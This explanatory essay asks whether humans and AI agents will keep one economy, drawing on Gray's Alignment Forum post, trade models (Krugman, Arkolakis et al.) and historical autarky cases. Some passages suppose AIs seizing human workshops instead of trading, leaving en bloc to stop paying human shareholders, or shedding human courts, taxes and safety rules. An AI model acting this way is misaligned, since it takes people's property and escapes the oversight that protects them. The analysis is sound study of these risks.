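# Why humans and AIs may keep sharing one economy: market size, trading links, and when the arguments fail

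## The two arguments for a single economy

Until recently, a person was behind nearly every decision to buy or sell. AI agents, programs that pursue a task over many steps without asking a person at each one, can compare offers, negotiate and pay, so they can take part in an economy much as a firm or household does. If agents come to do a large share of the world's buying and selling, they may do it within the existing human economy, or they may trade mostly among themselves, in an economy with little use for human customers or workers. People's incomes and the influence they keep over what AIs do depend on which of these happens.

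Matthew "Vaniver" Gray wrote a post about "parallel economies" on the Alignment Forum, a website where researchers discuss how to make AI systems pursue the aims people intend. He gave two reasons to expect a single economy. The first is that a larger economy benefits every actor in it on net. The second is that the trading links that matter most may involve humans, either because some critical links run from human to human or because the links between humans and AIs are larger than the links among AIs. The post is a few paragraphs long and has no data or formal model to support either reason. Both are plausible, but Gray also describes how they could fail.

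### Where one economy ends and another begins

Gray describes an economy as a graph, a set of nodes connected by links, where each node is a trader. Economies can contain smaller economies. A person works in a company, which has an internal economy, and both the person and the company trade in national and global markets. The boundary of an economy is therefore partly arbitrary, but it makes most sense where dense links give way to sparse ones. Two villages that sell each other a few cheeses a year are, for most purposes, two economies. If they get a good road between them, they may become one economy without anyone deciding that they should.

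A link is a trading relation between two parties, and its weight is the value that passes through it. Gray measures how heavily two groups connect by counting the links between their members. Value is a safer measure when AIs are involved, because they can make a huge number of tiny trades; for example, a million one-cent purchases total only $10,000.

A trading link is human-human, human-AI or AI-AI depending on who decides on each side of the trade, regardless of who owns the AI. *Virtual Agent Economies*, a Google DeepMind paper (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025), describes two personal assistants that want the same holiday accommodation on the same date and bid for it through a third agent, with one assistant perhaps paying the other to give way. Every link in this example is AI-AI, but the assistants are bidding because two humans want a holiday. An economy could therefore have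 a great deal of AI-AI trade and still run entirely for human customers.

Counting who trades with whom can't settle whether there is one economy or two, because the answer depends on what each side would lose without the other's trade. In an integrated economy, each large group would lose materially if its trade with the rest stopped. Under separation, one group trades almost wholly within itself and would lose little if outside trade stopped. Humans might rely heavily on AIs that hardly need them, and the economy would then not be integrated.

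Tomašev and colleagues use a different idea, permeability, which is how far developments inside the AI agents' markets can affect the human economy, and the reverse. They expect that, unless someone changes course, a vast and probably permeable agent economy will emerge by accident. They write that a fully permeable, unplanned one would amount to AI agents simply taking part in the existing human economy. This partly supports Gray's two reasons, but two economies can affect each other without needing each other. Their main worry about permeability is contagion, in which a crash among fast-trading agents spills over into human livelihoods, and that could happen even if the agents had little use for human trade. They also reason that no agent economy will ever be fully sealed, at least if it is to have value. That holds for value to the people who build it, but a sealed economy that AIs ran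 for themselves could still be worth a lot to the AIs.

### How the two could come apart

Friction is everything a trade requires beyond the price: finding a partner, explaining what is wanted, checking the work, waiting, paying and enforcing the deal. According to Gray, if AI-AI links have much lower friction than the others, the part of the economy made up of AI-AI links could split off, much as the global economy can fragment when trade barriers rise or political order breaks down.

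This can happen without anyone intending it, as long as each agent prefers the supplier that is easier to deal with. Tomašev and colleagues note that some impermeability may emerge naturally if humans and AIs have practical difficulty transacting. They add that no single actor controls how permeable the boundary is, which makes a deliberate wall hard to build. It would also make an accidental wall hard to remove, because one firm that kept dealing with humans would raise its own costs and do little to change the boundary.

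Gray's other worry is that the two economies could separate in practice while staying formally linked, with everything of interest happening among AIs. He sees this as a possible task for AI alignment, which could take two forms. One is to secure "continuity of value" between the two economies, presumably so that what AIs produce for each other still reflects what humans care about. The other is to keep the links between humans and AIs robust enough that humans always remain relevant economic actors. The first could succeed even if the economies separated, while the second aims to prevent separation.

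### Why the speed of AI progress comes into it

Gray calls the choice between an integrated and a separate AI economy one of the main differences between predictions of "slow" and "fast" takeoff. Takeoff is the period in which AI goes from having a modest effect on the world to an overwhelming one. AI Impacts, a research group, describes two ways to define its speed. The philosopher Nick Bostrom used calendar time, with a slow takeoff lasting decades or centuries, a moderate one months or years, and a fast one minutes to days. The AI researcher Paul Christiano calls takeoff slow if world output doubles over a complete four-year interval before the first one-year interval in which it doubles. Doubling in four years takes growth of about 19% a year, so "slow" is a relative term. Tom Davidson, who has tried to model slow takeoff, thinks "slow" is a misnomer, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Davidson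 on Takeoff Speeds*. He predicts that AIs will go from being able to do 20% of human jobs, weighted by economic value, to all of them in about three years.

*Takeoff speeds* (Christiano, 2018) describes fast takeoff as a breakthrough within a small group and slow takeoff as a continuous acceleration spread more widely. Christiano thinks slow takeoff is more likely because someone will work out how to build a slightly worse version of a powerful AI before anyone builds the powerful one, and the slightly worse version would already transform the world. If he is right, AI will develop within the existing economy, with customers and suppliers from the start. A sudden breakthrough could instead produce an enormously capable system with almost no trading partners.

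Takeoff speed is only loosely related to how integrated AI is with the human economy, though. *A slow takeoff might still look fast* divides the economy into a part that AI drives and a part that it doesn't, and shows that the AI part can grow steadily for years before it noticeably affects the total. Suppose the AI part quadruples every year while the rest stands still. The first one-year doubling of total output starts when the AI part is half the size of the rest. Four years earlier, the AI part was about 0.2% of the rest, so total output grew by only about half over those four years. By Christiano's definition this takeoff is fast, even though the AI part grew smoothly throughout and may have been selling to human customers all along.

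A smooth takeoff also doesn't guarantee that humans and AIs will keep sharing one economy. *Nice-ish smooth takeoff probably kills us in a few decades* discusses a science-fiction scenario in which AI begins more or less under control, Earth becomes a protected zone, and something like property rights survives. But AIs and uploads (digital copies of human minds) coordinate through a system called "Economics 2.0" that ordinary humans are too slow to take part in. Because the scenario is fictional, it shows only that one can consistently accept a slow takeoff and still expect the economies to separate.

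### What comparative advantage proves

The oldest reason to think that AIs would keep trading with humans is comparative advantage. A party has a comparative advantage in a good if it gives up less of other goods to make it than others would, even if it is worse at making everything. A party's gains from trade are how much better off it is than it would be in autarky, which means having no outside trade.

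Suppose a group of humans and a group of AIs both need written reports and machine repairs. In a day, the humans can produce 4 reports, 4 repairs, or any mix of the two. The AIs can produce 60 reports or 20 repairs. The AIs are better at both, but they give up 3 reports for each repair they make, while the humans give up only 1. Both sides therefore gain from trading at any rate between 1 and 3 reports per repair. The table assumes that without trade, each side splits its day evenly between the two tasks, and that with trade, the humans make only repairs and sell two of them.

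| What each side ends the day with | Humans | AIs |
|---|---|---|
| Autarky | 2 reports, 2 repairs | 30 reports, 10 repairs |
| Trade at 2 reports per repair | 4 reports, 2 repairs | 32 reports, 10 repairs |
| Trade at 3 reports per repair | 6 reports, 2 repairs | 30 reports, 10 repairs |

At a price of 2, each side gains 2 reports, so a trader can be worse at everything and still be useful. People often underrate this result.

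The argument doesn't establish how large the gain is. At a price of two reports per repair, trade raises the value of the humans' goods, measured in reports, by a third (from 6 to 8) and the AIs' by 4% (from 50 to 52). If the AI group grows tenfold while the human group stays the same, the same two repairs raise the AIs' total by only 0.4%. A little extra work in trading could cancel that gain. If explaining and checking each repair takes the AIs as long as writing one report, they gain nothing by buying at this price.

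The theory doesn't set the wage either. A human day's work is worth from 4 to 12 reports, depending on the price of a repair. If many AIs compete for human repairs while still making most of their own, they will bid the price up to 3 reports, and humans will get the whole gain from trade. If the AIs buy as a single bloc, they can hold the price near 1. The theory doesn't guarantee that any of these wages is enough to live on. Self-sufficiency sets a minimum for human welfare only if humans still have the land, tools and energy to return to it.

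The example also assumes that the humans keep their property. Suppose their workshop and electricity could run extra AIs that write 6 reports a day. Trading at a price of 2 brings the AIs 2 reports, while taking the workshop would bring them 6, minus whatever they lose in seizing it. Whether they trade or take depends on law, force and what the AIs want, none of which comparative advantage explains.

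### Three claims that are easily run together

The same example shows that "trade benefits both sides", "growth benefits everyone" and "nobody would gain by leaving" are different claims, though they sound alike.

At a price of 3 reports per repair, a human day earns 12 reports. Suppose the AIs then get better at repairs and can make 60 a day instead of 20. The economy as a whole can produce more, but the AIs now give up only 1 report for each repair, the same as the humans do. Neither side can gain by trading, so a human day earns 4 reports again. Trade never left the humans worse off than they would have been without it, but growth still cut their earnings by two-thirds.

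A single AI that cut itself off from every other trader might lose nearly everything, but if all the AIs left together, they would keep their trade with one another. They would lose only their gains from trading with humans, which are zero at a price of 3. If taxes or compliance took even one report a day from them, they would do better outside the shared economy. Game theorists say an arrangement is in the "core" when no group could do better by leaving with what it has. An arrangement can fail that test even if every member is better off in it than alone.

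Gray's first reason rules out this kind of exit only if the extra market size that humans provide benefits AIs by more than it costs them to deal with humans. A general benefit from being in a large economy is not enough. His phrase "on net" also needs care, because a total can rise while some of the people in it lose.

Judging a particular case starts with what a larger economy is worth to each side. Adam Smith argued that bigger markets allow finer specialisation, but this may not benefit humans and AIs equally. The next questions are what past separations cost, why they happened anyway, and whether growth in the total reaches everyone. It also matters which links carry the most value, which links the others depend on, and how the cost of dealing with a human compares with the cost of dealing with an AI. The remaining questions are whether the AI side could do without humans, whether it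 would choose to, and whether both sides would pay to keep the ties that appear in contracts and ownership records.

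## Working out what a larger economy is worth to each side

Adam Smith argued that the size of the market limits the division of labour, the splitting of work among specialists. His example, in the chapter *That the Division of Labour is Limited* of *The Wealth of Nations* (1776), is a nail-maker in the remote Scottish Highlands. The man could make 1,000 nails a day, or 300,000 in a working year of 300 days, but he couldn't sell even one day's output in a year. So nobody there makes only nails, and a country smith does every kind of ironwork. Gray applies the same reasoning to farming. A full-time farmer on an island with one inhabitant would grow far more than anyone could eat. On a planet of ten billion people, even an investment with a small proportional payoff is worth making.

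Adam Smith noticed that transport changes the size of a market. In his day, a ship with a crew of six or eight could carry as much between London and Edinburgh as 50 wagons, 100 men and 400 horses. Cheaper transport brought distant customers within reach without any growth in population. A market's size therefore depends on how hard it is to trade as well as on the number of traders.

The economist Allyn Young thought that Smith had missed the main way specialisation leads to better methods. Splitting a complex job into simple steps allows machines to do some of them, but a machine pays for itself only if there is enough work for it. Young (1928) wrote in *Increasing Returns and Economic Progress* that it would be wasteful to make a hammer to drive a single nail, or to fill a factory with special lathes and presses to build a hundred cars. The same reasoning applies to machines that make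 other machines.

Young also argued that the size of a market is its buying power, which depends on its capacity to produce. Eight billion humans with little to sell would therefore be a small market for AIs. Young added that the benefits of a larger market take time to arrive, because people must learn new trades and capital must build up. AIs that can copy a trained system would lose less time to learning than humans would.

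### Sharing a fixed cost

A fixed cost stays the same however many units a producer sells. Suppose a program that checks contracts costs $10 million to develop and $2 to supply to each buyer. One million humans and 40 million AIs want it, and the developer charges everyone the same price, just enough to cover costs.

| Price per buyer | Each side develops its own | Both sides share one |
|---|---|---|
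| Humans (1 million buyers) | $12.00 | $2.24 |
| AIs (40 million buyers) | $2.25 | $2.24 |

Sharing one program saves the $10 million that a second would cost. Humans get about $9.76 million of that, and each AI saves 0.6 cents. Both sides gain, as Gray's first reason requires, but if serving humans added one cent to the cost of each AI's copy, the AIs would do better with their own program.

Humans could make sharing more attractive to AIs by paying a higher price. If humans paid $7 each, the AIs' price would fall to about $2.13, and humans would still pay much less than $12. A small group can therefore give up part of its gain to give a large group more reason to keep sharing, if sellers can charge the two groups different prices.

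In 1979 Paul Krugman showed that fixed costs can make trade worthwhile even between economies with identical abilities. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences works through a version of his model in *Trade and Geography* (2008). Each firm makes a different product, using a fixed amount of labour to start production and a constant amount for each unit. Buyers like variety, and new firms enter until profits fall to zero. A larger workforce supports proportionately more products, with the same output of each.

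Suppose starting a product takes 100 workers, each unit takes one more, and buyers' taste for variety lets firms charge 20% above the cost of an extra unit. A firm breaks even when it sells 500 units, which takes 600 workers, so an economy of 6,000 workers has ten products. If two such economies trade freely, their buyers can choose from 20. Each buyer consumes half as much of each product but twice as many kinds, which in this model is worth a 15% rise in real wages. In Krugman's original version, firms also produce more of each good, which lowers its unit cost.

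Krugman's model fills a gap in the argument from comparative advantage. In the earlier example of reports and repairs, humans and AIs had no reason to trade once both gave up one report for each repair. In Krugman's model, they would still trade as long as each side made products the other didn't.

If one side is much larger, the smaller side again benefits more. If one economy has 40 times the other's workforce, free trade more than doubles real wages in the small economy and raises them by 0.5% in the large one. In 1980 Krugman added transport costs and found that firms tend to concentrate near the largest market, where they can produce on a large scale and ship less. If friction between humans and AIs acts like transport costs, firms will tend to design for AI customers first, and humans will pay extra to have products adapted to them.

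Chaney and Ossa (2012), in *Market Size, Division of Labor, and Firm Productivity*, bring Krugman's model closer to Smith's by adding a sequence of tasks that specialists perform. Variety and specialisation can therefore both operate in the same market.

### Ideas that everyone can use at once

*Endogenous Technological Change* (Romer, 1989) describes technology as nonrival because any number of people can use the design of a hammer at the same time, though only one can use the hammer itself. Technology is also partially excludable, because patents or secrecy can keep some users out. An inventor pays for a discovery once and can recover the cost from all the buyers, so a larger market makes more research worth doing.

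In Romer's model, joining world markets raises the rate of growth. But a large population isn't enough, because growth depends on the stock of human capital, meaning people's skills and training. The value to AIs of keeping humans in the economy would then depend less on the number of humans than on whether they can still contribute to research.

Rivera-Batiz and Romer (1991), in *Economic Integration and Endogenous Growth*, distinguish the flow of goods from the flow of ideas. They imagine two identical economies separated by a barrier to goods, people and ideas, and compare two accounts of research. In the first, researchers build on every existing design, so access to more designs helps them invent faster. In the second, research needs the same labour and equipment as manufacturing, and knowledge of past designs doesn't help. Removing the barrier permanently raises growth under both accounts.

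They chose similar economies and set aside trade between a rich country and a poor one, so their result doesn't show that a huge AI economy would gain much from a small human one. Ideas can also travel without trade. AIs could read published human research without buying anything from humans, and after a separation they would keep whatever they had already learned. They would lose only later discoveries that humans kept secret, or that humans would make only if AIs paid for them.

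### When a bigger market adds little

Becker and Murphy (1994), in *The Division of Labor, Coordination Costs, and Knowledge*, argue that something other than market size usually limits specialisation. Specialists have to fit their work together, and as their number grows they have more chances to misunderstand each other, shirk, or hold out for a larger share. By a team, Becker and Murphy mean everyone who cooperates on a product, including people at different firms. Net output per member is

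y = B(H, n) − C(n)

where n is the number of people in the team, H is the general knowledge available, B is the benefit per member from specialising, and C is the coordination cost per member. It pays to add specialists until the extra benefit of one more equals the extra cost. If a team reaches that point before it includes everyone in the market, a larger market won't make it more specialised.

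Suppose the benefit per member is ten times the square root of the team's size and the coordination cost per member equals the size. Net output per member is then highest in a team of 25, at 25 each. Expanding the market from 1,000 people to 41,000 changes neither the best team size nor the output per member. But halving the coordination cost would raise the best size to 100 and double net output to 50 each.

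Becker and Murphy point out that every large city has many people with similar specialised skills, such as paediatricians and copy editors. If market size were the main limit on specialisation, these workers would have divided their fields further. The several pin factories in Smith's England could likewise have combined and specialised more. Becker and Murphy admit that hidden differences in quality or separate local markets could explain such cases, so the examples make their view plausible but don't prove it.

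Becker and Murphy's argument suggests checking whether many AIs already compete to sell nearly the same specialised service. If they do, the AI market is probably large enough to support that specialty, and human customers will do little to divide the work further. Human customers could still help pay for the service, because the cost of writing a program doesn't rise with the number of buyers. Becker and Murphy's objection is about the division of work and largely doesn't affect the saving from sharing a fixed cost.

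More knowledge or easier coordination would also make larger teams worthwhile, and market size could then again limit how large they grow. AIs that coordinated very well might therefore benefit more from a large market. They could also supply much of that market themselves by becoming more numerous.

### A formula for the loss from separation

Arkolakis, Costinot and Rodríguez-Clare (2012), in *New Trade Models, Same Old Gains?*, found that a wide class of trade models, including Krugman's 1980 model, give the same answer when one asks how much a country would lose by going into autarky. The answer depends on only two numbers. The own-spending share, λ, is the fraction of a group's spending that goes to its own members' products. The trade elasticity, θ, measures how readily buyers switch: if the cost of trading rises by 1%, purchases from outside fall by about θ% relative to purchases from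 inside. Then

loss from autarky = 1 − λ^(1/θ)

The loss is a fraction of real income. Arkolakis and colleagues write the elasticity as a negative number, so θ here is their figure with the sign reversed.

Their simplest case, in which each country makes one distinct good, shows where the formula comes from. Suppose a group spends 40% of its income on outside goods. If those goods become 1% more expensive, its real income falls by about 0.4%. Buyers also shift some spending towards inside goods, and θ measures how much they shift for each 1% rise in cost. One can therefore infer the change in prices from the change in spending, and then calculate the loss of income. Adding up these small losses until the group buys nothing from outside gives the formula.

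For the United States in 2000, Arkolakis and colleagues put imports at 7% of total spending, so λ was 0.93. Studies of trade between countries gave elasticities from 5 to 10. The formula then implies that ending all foreign trade would have reduced the country's real income by only 0.7% to 1.4%.

The result rests on several assumptions:

- Buyers value variety and substitute between products at a constant rate.
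- Labour is the only factor of production, and each extra unit of a product costs the same to make.
- Competition is either perfect or among many firms that each sell their own product.
- Trade balances, so each group sells as much to the other as it buys.
- Total profits are a constant share of total revenue.
- The trade elasticity is the same for every outside supplier and stays the same all the way to autarky.

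The formula also requires the change to come from outside and to leave the group's workforce and ability to supply itself unchanged. If humans lost land or power stations when the economies separated, they would lose more than the formula implies. Because the formula treats each group as a single average buyer, it doesn't show that some humans could lose much more than others.

### Who has a reason to keep the link

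Suppose, for illustration, that humans spend 60% of their money on human products and AIs spend 99% of theirs on AI products. With θ = 5, separation would reduce humans' real income by 9.7% and AIs' by 0.2%. If trade balances, the 40% of human spending that goes to AI products must equal in value the 1% of AI spending that goes to human products, so the AI side's total spending must be 40 times the humans' total.

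The elasticity changes the size of the losses much more than the imbalance between them:

| Trade elasticity θ | Human loss (λ = 0.60) | AI loss (λ = 0.99) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 1.0% |
| 2 | 22.5% | 0.5% |
| 5 | 9.7% | 0.2% |
| 10 | 5.0% | 0.1% |

At every elasticity in the table, humans lose 40 to 50 times as large a share of their income as AIs do. Both sides gain from trade, but humans have much more reason to keep it going. A 0.2% loss for AIs is probably too small for the economy to count as integrated.

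A small percentage of a very large economy can still be a lot of money. If humans spend $100 in total, the AIs in this example spend $4,000. Separation would cost humans $9.70 and AIs about $8, so the losses are nearly equal in dollars. Whether about $8 is enough to keep the AIs trading depends on how much it costs them to maintain the link.

If that cost is proportional to the trade, the link may be fairly secure. AIs gain about $8 from buying $40 of human products, so friction would have to cost them a fifth of what they buy to cancel the gain. But if maintaining the link imposes a cost on the whole AI economy, for example through a rule that slows every transaction to a speed humans can follow, 0.2% of the economy's spending would be enough. Suppose the AI economy grows tenfold but still buys $40 of human products. Its gain is still about $8, which is now only 0.02% of its spending, so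 a much smaller percentage cost across the economy would outweigh the benefit of trading with humans.

Human shareholders could also receive income from AIs without selling them anything. Suppose humans buy $40 of AI products, paying $30 from sales of human products and $10 from AI firms' dividends. If AIs still spend 1% of their money on human products, they gain roughly $6 from trade but pay out $10 in dividends. As a bloc, they would be about $4 better off if they left and stopped paying dividends. Owning AI firms would therefore make humans richer but also give AIs a reason to leave, unless law or the AIs' own aims prevented it.

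### What could make the formula wrong

A calculation based on the overall share of spending can miss an input that has no good substitute. Arkolakis and colleagues say the simple formula fails when there are several sectors or firms trade inputs, although the same reasoning gives more general versions. Suppose AIs always spend 2% of their income on one sector, buy half of that sector's products from humans, and buy nothing else from them. Their own-spending share is still 99%. If the elasticity in that sector is only 0.5, applying the formula to the sector and weighting the result by the sector's share of spending gives a loss of 2.7%, more than 13 times the earlier estimate.

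The loss could be even greater if production can't continue without the input. In Becker and Murphy's model, a product requires every task in a range, and output can't exceed the output of the task done least. If only humans could do one of these tasks, production would stop without them, even if their work took a tiny share of spending. But this would protect humans only until AIs learned to do the task or found a way around it. Judging a particular case therefore requires listing the inputs AIs buy from humans and estimating how long each would take to replace. The same applies to humans, who could come to rely on AI services that they can no longer provide for themselves.

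The formula also leaves out any effect of shared ideas on growth. It compares two levels of income, while Rivera-Batiz and Romer show that integration can permanently change the growth rate. If contact with humans added just 0.1 percentage points to the AI side's annual growth, its income after 20 years would be about 2% higher, ten times the 0.2% gain in the example. Such a benefit could give AIs a much stronger reason to stay connected, but it is hard to know whether it exists, and it would be a reason to trade only if they couldn't get the same ideas without trading.

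Economists have also questioned how the formula handles variety. Behrens, Kanemoto and Murata show in *New Trade Models* that when the number of products responds to foreign shocks, the estimated gain depends on how one measures the satisfaction buyers get from variety. Two analysts could therefore agree on every price and quantity and still disagree about the loss. The assumption that firms' margins over cost are constant seems to matter less. When Arkolakis, Costinot and colleagues let margins vary in *The Elusive Procompetitive Effects of Trade*, they found slightly lower gains.

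The elasticity, θ, is the least certain number when the formula is applied to humans and AIs, because the estimates of 5 to 10 come from trade between countries. They reflect how easily buyers switch between, say, German and Japanese machinery, and there is no good reason to expect the same figure for human and AI work. If AIs can do nearly everything humans do, θ could be far higher and the AIs' loss close to zero. If AIs want things only humans can supply, such as legal authority or a human's personal attention, θ could be low for those purchases.

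The two sides could also have different elasticities, and each could change over time. AIs might find human work easier to replace as they improved, while humans might find AI work harder to replace as they lost skills. With an elasticity of 20 for AIs and 2 for humans, and the same spending shares as before, AIs would lose 0.05% of their income if the two economies separated, and humans would lose 22.5%.

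## What past separations cost and why they happened

If a larger economy benefits everyone in it, countries that cut themselves off from trade should have been poorer for it. Two of the best-studied ones lost roughly 5% to 9% of their income. Governments have accepted losses that large to protect themselves from an enemy or to stay in power.

### Japan's opening

The ruling Tokugawa clan closed Japan in 1639. Only Dutch and Chinese merchants could trade there, and the Dutch could send one ship a year. An American naval squadron sailed into Tokyo harbour in 1853, and Japan later agreed to a treaty that opened its ports in July 1859. Within seven years, the country went from almost no foreign trade to almost free trade.

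In *An Empirical Assessment of the Comparative Advantage Gains from Trade*, Bernhofen and Brown (2005) used Japan's sudden opening to trade to estimate how much more income the country would have needed in 1851–53 to afford what it could have consumed by trading. They valued the goods Japan imported and exported under free trade at the prices Japanese buyers had paid before the opening. At those prices the imports were worth more than the exports, because Japan could now buy goods abroad more cheaply than it had been making them at home. The difference was at most 8% or 9% of GDP. The true gain would be smaller if silk and tea, the main exports, cost more to make as output grew.

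The estimate depends on incomplete records. Bernhofen and Brown had pre-opening prices for only 61% of imports by value, and they had to infer Japan's GDP. Different assumptions give results from 5.4% to 9.1%.

Bernhofen and Brown also deliberately left growth out of their estimate by using years before Japan began importing Western technology on a large scale. Between the 1780s and 1840, new methods abroad cut the real price of cotton cloth and yarn by three-quarters, while the Japanese still spun and wove by hand. Bernhofen and Brown think trade's effect on growth is probably much larger than the gain they measured. For example, if isolation slowed growth by only 0.2 percentage points a year, income after 200 years would be about a third lower than without isolation.

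Japan had also spent two centuries learning to live without foreign goods, so a country that closes after coming to rely on them could lose more than Japan gained by opening.

### The American embargo

The United States nearly closed its economy to foreign trade in December 1807, when Congress banned American ships from sailing to foreign ports and foreign ships from loading cargo in American ones. The embargo lasted 14 months. Exports of American goods fell from $49 million in 1807 to $9 million in 1808. Prices of the main exports fell by about 27%, and prices of imported goods rose by about a third.

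Irwin (2005), in *The Welfare Cost of Autarky*, valued US trade from 1807 at embargo prices. The imports were worth $46.9 million more than the exports and shipping services that had paid for them, a first measure of what Americans lost. He then subtracted about $14 million, mostly for customs revenue on goods that still arrived and for what Americans could make or use instead. The remaining $33 million was about 5% of national income, and exports and shipping were then about 13%.

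Irwin had no consumption data and little on production, so he had to guess how much Americans switched to substitutes. He estimates the cost at 4.2% to 5.5%, but an earlier version of the paper, Irwin (2001), put it at 8%. Some trade continued during the embargo, and British interference had already restricted trade before it, so the full gains from trade were probably larger than 5%.

The embargo gives a rough check on the gains-from-trade formula. Imports were 12.5% of national income in 1807. With a trade elasticity of 5, the formula predicts a loss of 2.6%, about half of Irwin's estimate. Matching his estimate requires an elasticity of about 2.7, so Americans found foreign goods harder to replace than the usual figures imply. This makes sense for a sudden break, since Irwin notes that 14 months was too short for much new manufacturing to start and that producers could have replaced far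 more imports with more time.

### The division of Germany

A separation can also hurt some places badly while barely affecting others. After the Second World War, a sealed border divided German regions that had traded with each other for centuries. *The Costs of Remoteness* (Redding and Sturm, 2008) compared West German cities within 75 kilometres of the new border with those further away. The two groups had grown at similar rates before the war, but during the division the border cities grew about 0.75 percentage points a year more slowly. By 1988 they were about a third smaller, relative to the other cities, than they would otherwise have been.

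Small cities, which depended more on customers elsewhere, lost 1.1 percentage points of growth a year. The estimate for large cities was 0.38 points, too small to distinguish reliably from zero. Redding and Sturm found little sign of harm beyond 75 kilometres. They checked whether declining industries, war damage, trade with Western Europe or fear of another war could explain the pattern, and concluded that lost access to markets was the main cause.

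The study measures population, not income. Many people could limit their losses by living in cities further west instead, so the residents of a city that shrank by a third were not necessarily a third poorer. The comparison also can't measure West Germany's total loss, and it leaves out East Germany, where the effect of lost trade would have been hard to separate from that of central planning.

The border cities' disadvantage fell from 1.25 percentage points a year in the 1950s to 0.4 in the 1980s. The adjustment took decades even though people on the western side could still trade with the rest of a growing market economy. None of these studies directly compares a fast break with a slow one. Together, they suggest that a fast break costs more at first because people have no time to find substitutes, while a long one may cost more in the end because the isolated side misses out on new technology.

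### Estimates for today's world economy

Recent estimates of the cost of a divided world economy vary by a factor of ten or more. The International Monetary Fund (IMF, 2023) said that greater trade restrictions could reduce world output by as much as 7% in the long term. Daily Sabah's *Fragmentation could cost global economy up to 7% of GDP* reported that IMF staff put the cost of limited fragmentation at 0.2%, and that some countries could lose 8% to 12% if technology split as well.

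In October 2026 the IMF's head, Kristalina Georgieva, said that forgone cooperation worried her even more than the 7% loss, according to Xinhua's *IMF, World Bank leaders warn fragmentation threatens growth* (2026). She meant duplicated investment, slower science and lost trust, most of which a calculation based on trade alone would miss. The Bulgarian newspaper 24 Chasa reported in *Kristalina Georgieva Warns of Growing Economic Losses Worldwide* that she said actual losses were still below 7% but rising.

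In September 2026, the World Trade Organization (WTO) published a higher range, putting the gap between deeper cooperation and a more fragmented system at 5% to 10% of world GDP by 2050 (reported in Nordqvist, 2026, *WTO puts the cost of trade fragmentation at up to 10%*). These are scenarios rather than forecasts, and part of the gap is a gain the world doesn't yet have, because the WTO expects a stronger trading system to add 2.9%.

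*Geoeconomic Fragmentation in a Multi-Country GVC Model* (Serfaty and Stumpner, 2026), a working paper from France's central bank, gives a much lower figure. In the model, world consumption would fall by only about 0.8% even if trade between a Western and an Eastern bloc became impossible. Each bloc would still have a large internal market and neutral countries to trade with.

Serfaty and Stumpner also find that losses are larger when the barrier is higher trading costs than when it is a tariff. A tariff raises revenue that governments can return to their citizens, whereas time spent on checks and delays is lost. Friction between humans and AIs would mostly waste resources without raising revenue.

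How much a party loses from a separation depends on its size and on how many other partners it has. When trade costs between the blocs rise by 20% in the model, China and Russia lose more than the United States or Europe because their trade networks are narrower. Neutral countries such as Vietnam and Mexico often gain because production moves to them. The World Economic Forum's *Trade and Financial Fragmentation Spreads Beyond Rivals as Costs Mount* (2026) is less optimistic about neutral countries, so it isn't safe to assume that they will benefit.

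### Why governments gave up the gains

Security was a motive in all three historical cases. The Tokugawa closed Japan because they saw Christian converts and their Portuguese supporters as a threat. Thomas Jefferson asked for the embargo because Britain was seizing American ships and forcing sailors into its navy, and the main alternatives were to submit or go to war. A government that fears invasion or revolt may accept a loss of 5% or 9% of income.

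Germany's division was less deliberate. The Allies drew the line to give their armies occupation zones of roughly equal population. By the end of the war, the United States and the Soviet Union had backed away from plans to split the country. The zones nevertheless became two states in 1949. East Germany then introduced central planning, which suppressed local trade across the border, and began building fences in 1952. A security boundary can thus become an economic one. Rules that confine some AI agents to isolated networks could have a similar effect if firms built separate markets inside and outside those networks.

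How long a separation lasts may depend on whether the people it hurts can end it. In December 1807 the House of Representatives voted 82 to 45 for Jefferson's embargo, with all 19 New England members of his party in favour. By February 1809 only one of the 14 New England members of his party who voted still supported it, and the House voted 82 to 33 against keeping it. Japanese farmers and merchants could not vote to reopen their country. Their rulers profited from the little trade that remained, because agents of the shogun's treasury bought the Dutch goods and the shogun resold them to wholesalers. Japan stayed closed for more than 200 years, until foreign warships arrived.

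Some people also gain when trade is cut off. Manufacturers in Philadelphia made more carpets, glass and soap during the embargo, and the city's lawyers had more shipping disputes to argue. Human workers who compete with AIs could likewise benefit from a barrier that made humans poorer overall.

Two sides can end up in a trade war that neither wants. In Serfaty and Stumpner's model, one bloc can gain by imposing a tariff, because the other has to accept lower prices for its exports. The other bloc's best response is to impose its own tariff. Both are then worse off than under free trade, but neither gains by dropping its tariff alone.

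The embargo also failed as a threat. Britain and France didn't change their policies towards American shipping, though Irwin notes that a later American ban on imports coincided with a British downturn and apparently helped change British policy. Refusing to trade puts pressure on the other side only if it loses enough. If AIs would lose 0.2% of their income, as in the earlier example, humans could expect little from threatening to stop trading.

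### The cost of sharing rules

*On the Number and Size of Nations* (Alesina and Spolaore, 1997) explains why people may prefer a smaller country even when a larger one costs each taxpayer less. A large country spreads the cost of courts, defence and other public services over more taxpayers, but it also puts people who want different things under one set of rules.

In the simplest version of their model, people live at even intervals along a line. Each country has one government at its centre, and people like its policies less the further away they live. If a government costs k, each unit of distance costs a person c, and the country has population s, the average cost per person is

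k/s + cs/4

As a country's size, s, grows, the cost per person of running the government, k/s, falls, while the loss from disagreement, cs/4, rises. Their sum is lowest when s = 2√(k/c). If disagreement becomes four times as harmful, the best size halves. Alesina and Spolaore also find that voting produces more countries than would be best on average, because people who break away ignore the higher taxes they leave for everyone else.

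Open trade affects the decision to separate because it lets a small country sell to a large market without sharing a government with it. Suppose a region is deciding whether to become independent. The numbers are illustrative percentages of its income.

| Cost to the region | Stay | Leave, border closed | Leave, trade open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running a government | 2 | 4 | 4 |
| Living under rules that suit others | 5 | 0 | 0 |
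| Lost trade | 0 | 9 | 1 |
| Total | 7 | 13 | 5 |

The region is better off leaving if trade stays open, but not if independence closes the border. Economic integration can therefore make political separation more attractive.

So Gray's first reason, the larger market, gives AIs a reason to keep trading with humans, but not to accept human courts, taxes or safety rules if they can trade without doing so. Humans could make following those rules a condition of trade, but that would work only if AIs valued the trade more than the freedom to set their own rules.

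The Old Order Amish, a Christian community in North America, show how a small group can keep some distance from a larger economy. They don't own cars or connect their homes to the electricity grid, but they sell furniture and farm produce to outsiders. American law has also made exceptions for them. Congress exempted self-employed members from Social Security in 1965, and in 1972 the Supreme Court allowed Amish parents to take their children out of school after eighth grade.

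Losing trade with the Amish would barely affect the American economy. The Amish keep their farms because American courts and police enforce their title to the land, as they do everyone else's. Humans could perhaps live similarly beside a much larger AI economy, but they would need someone powerful enough to keep protecting their property.

### Where humans and AIs differ from countries

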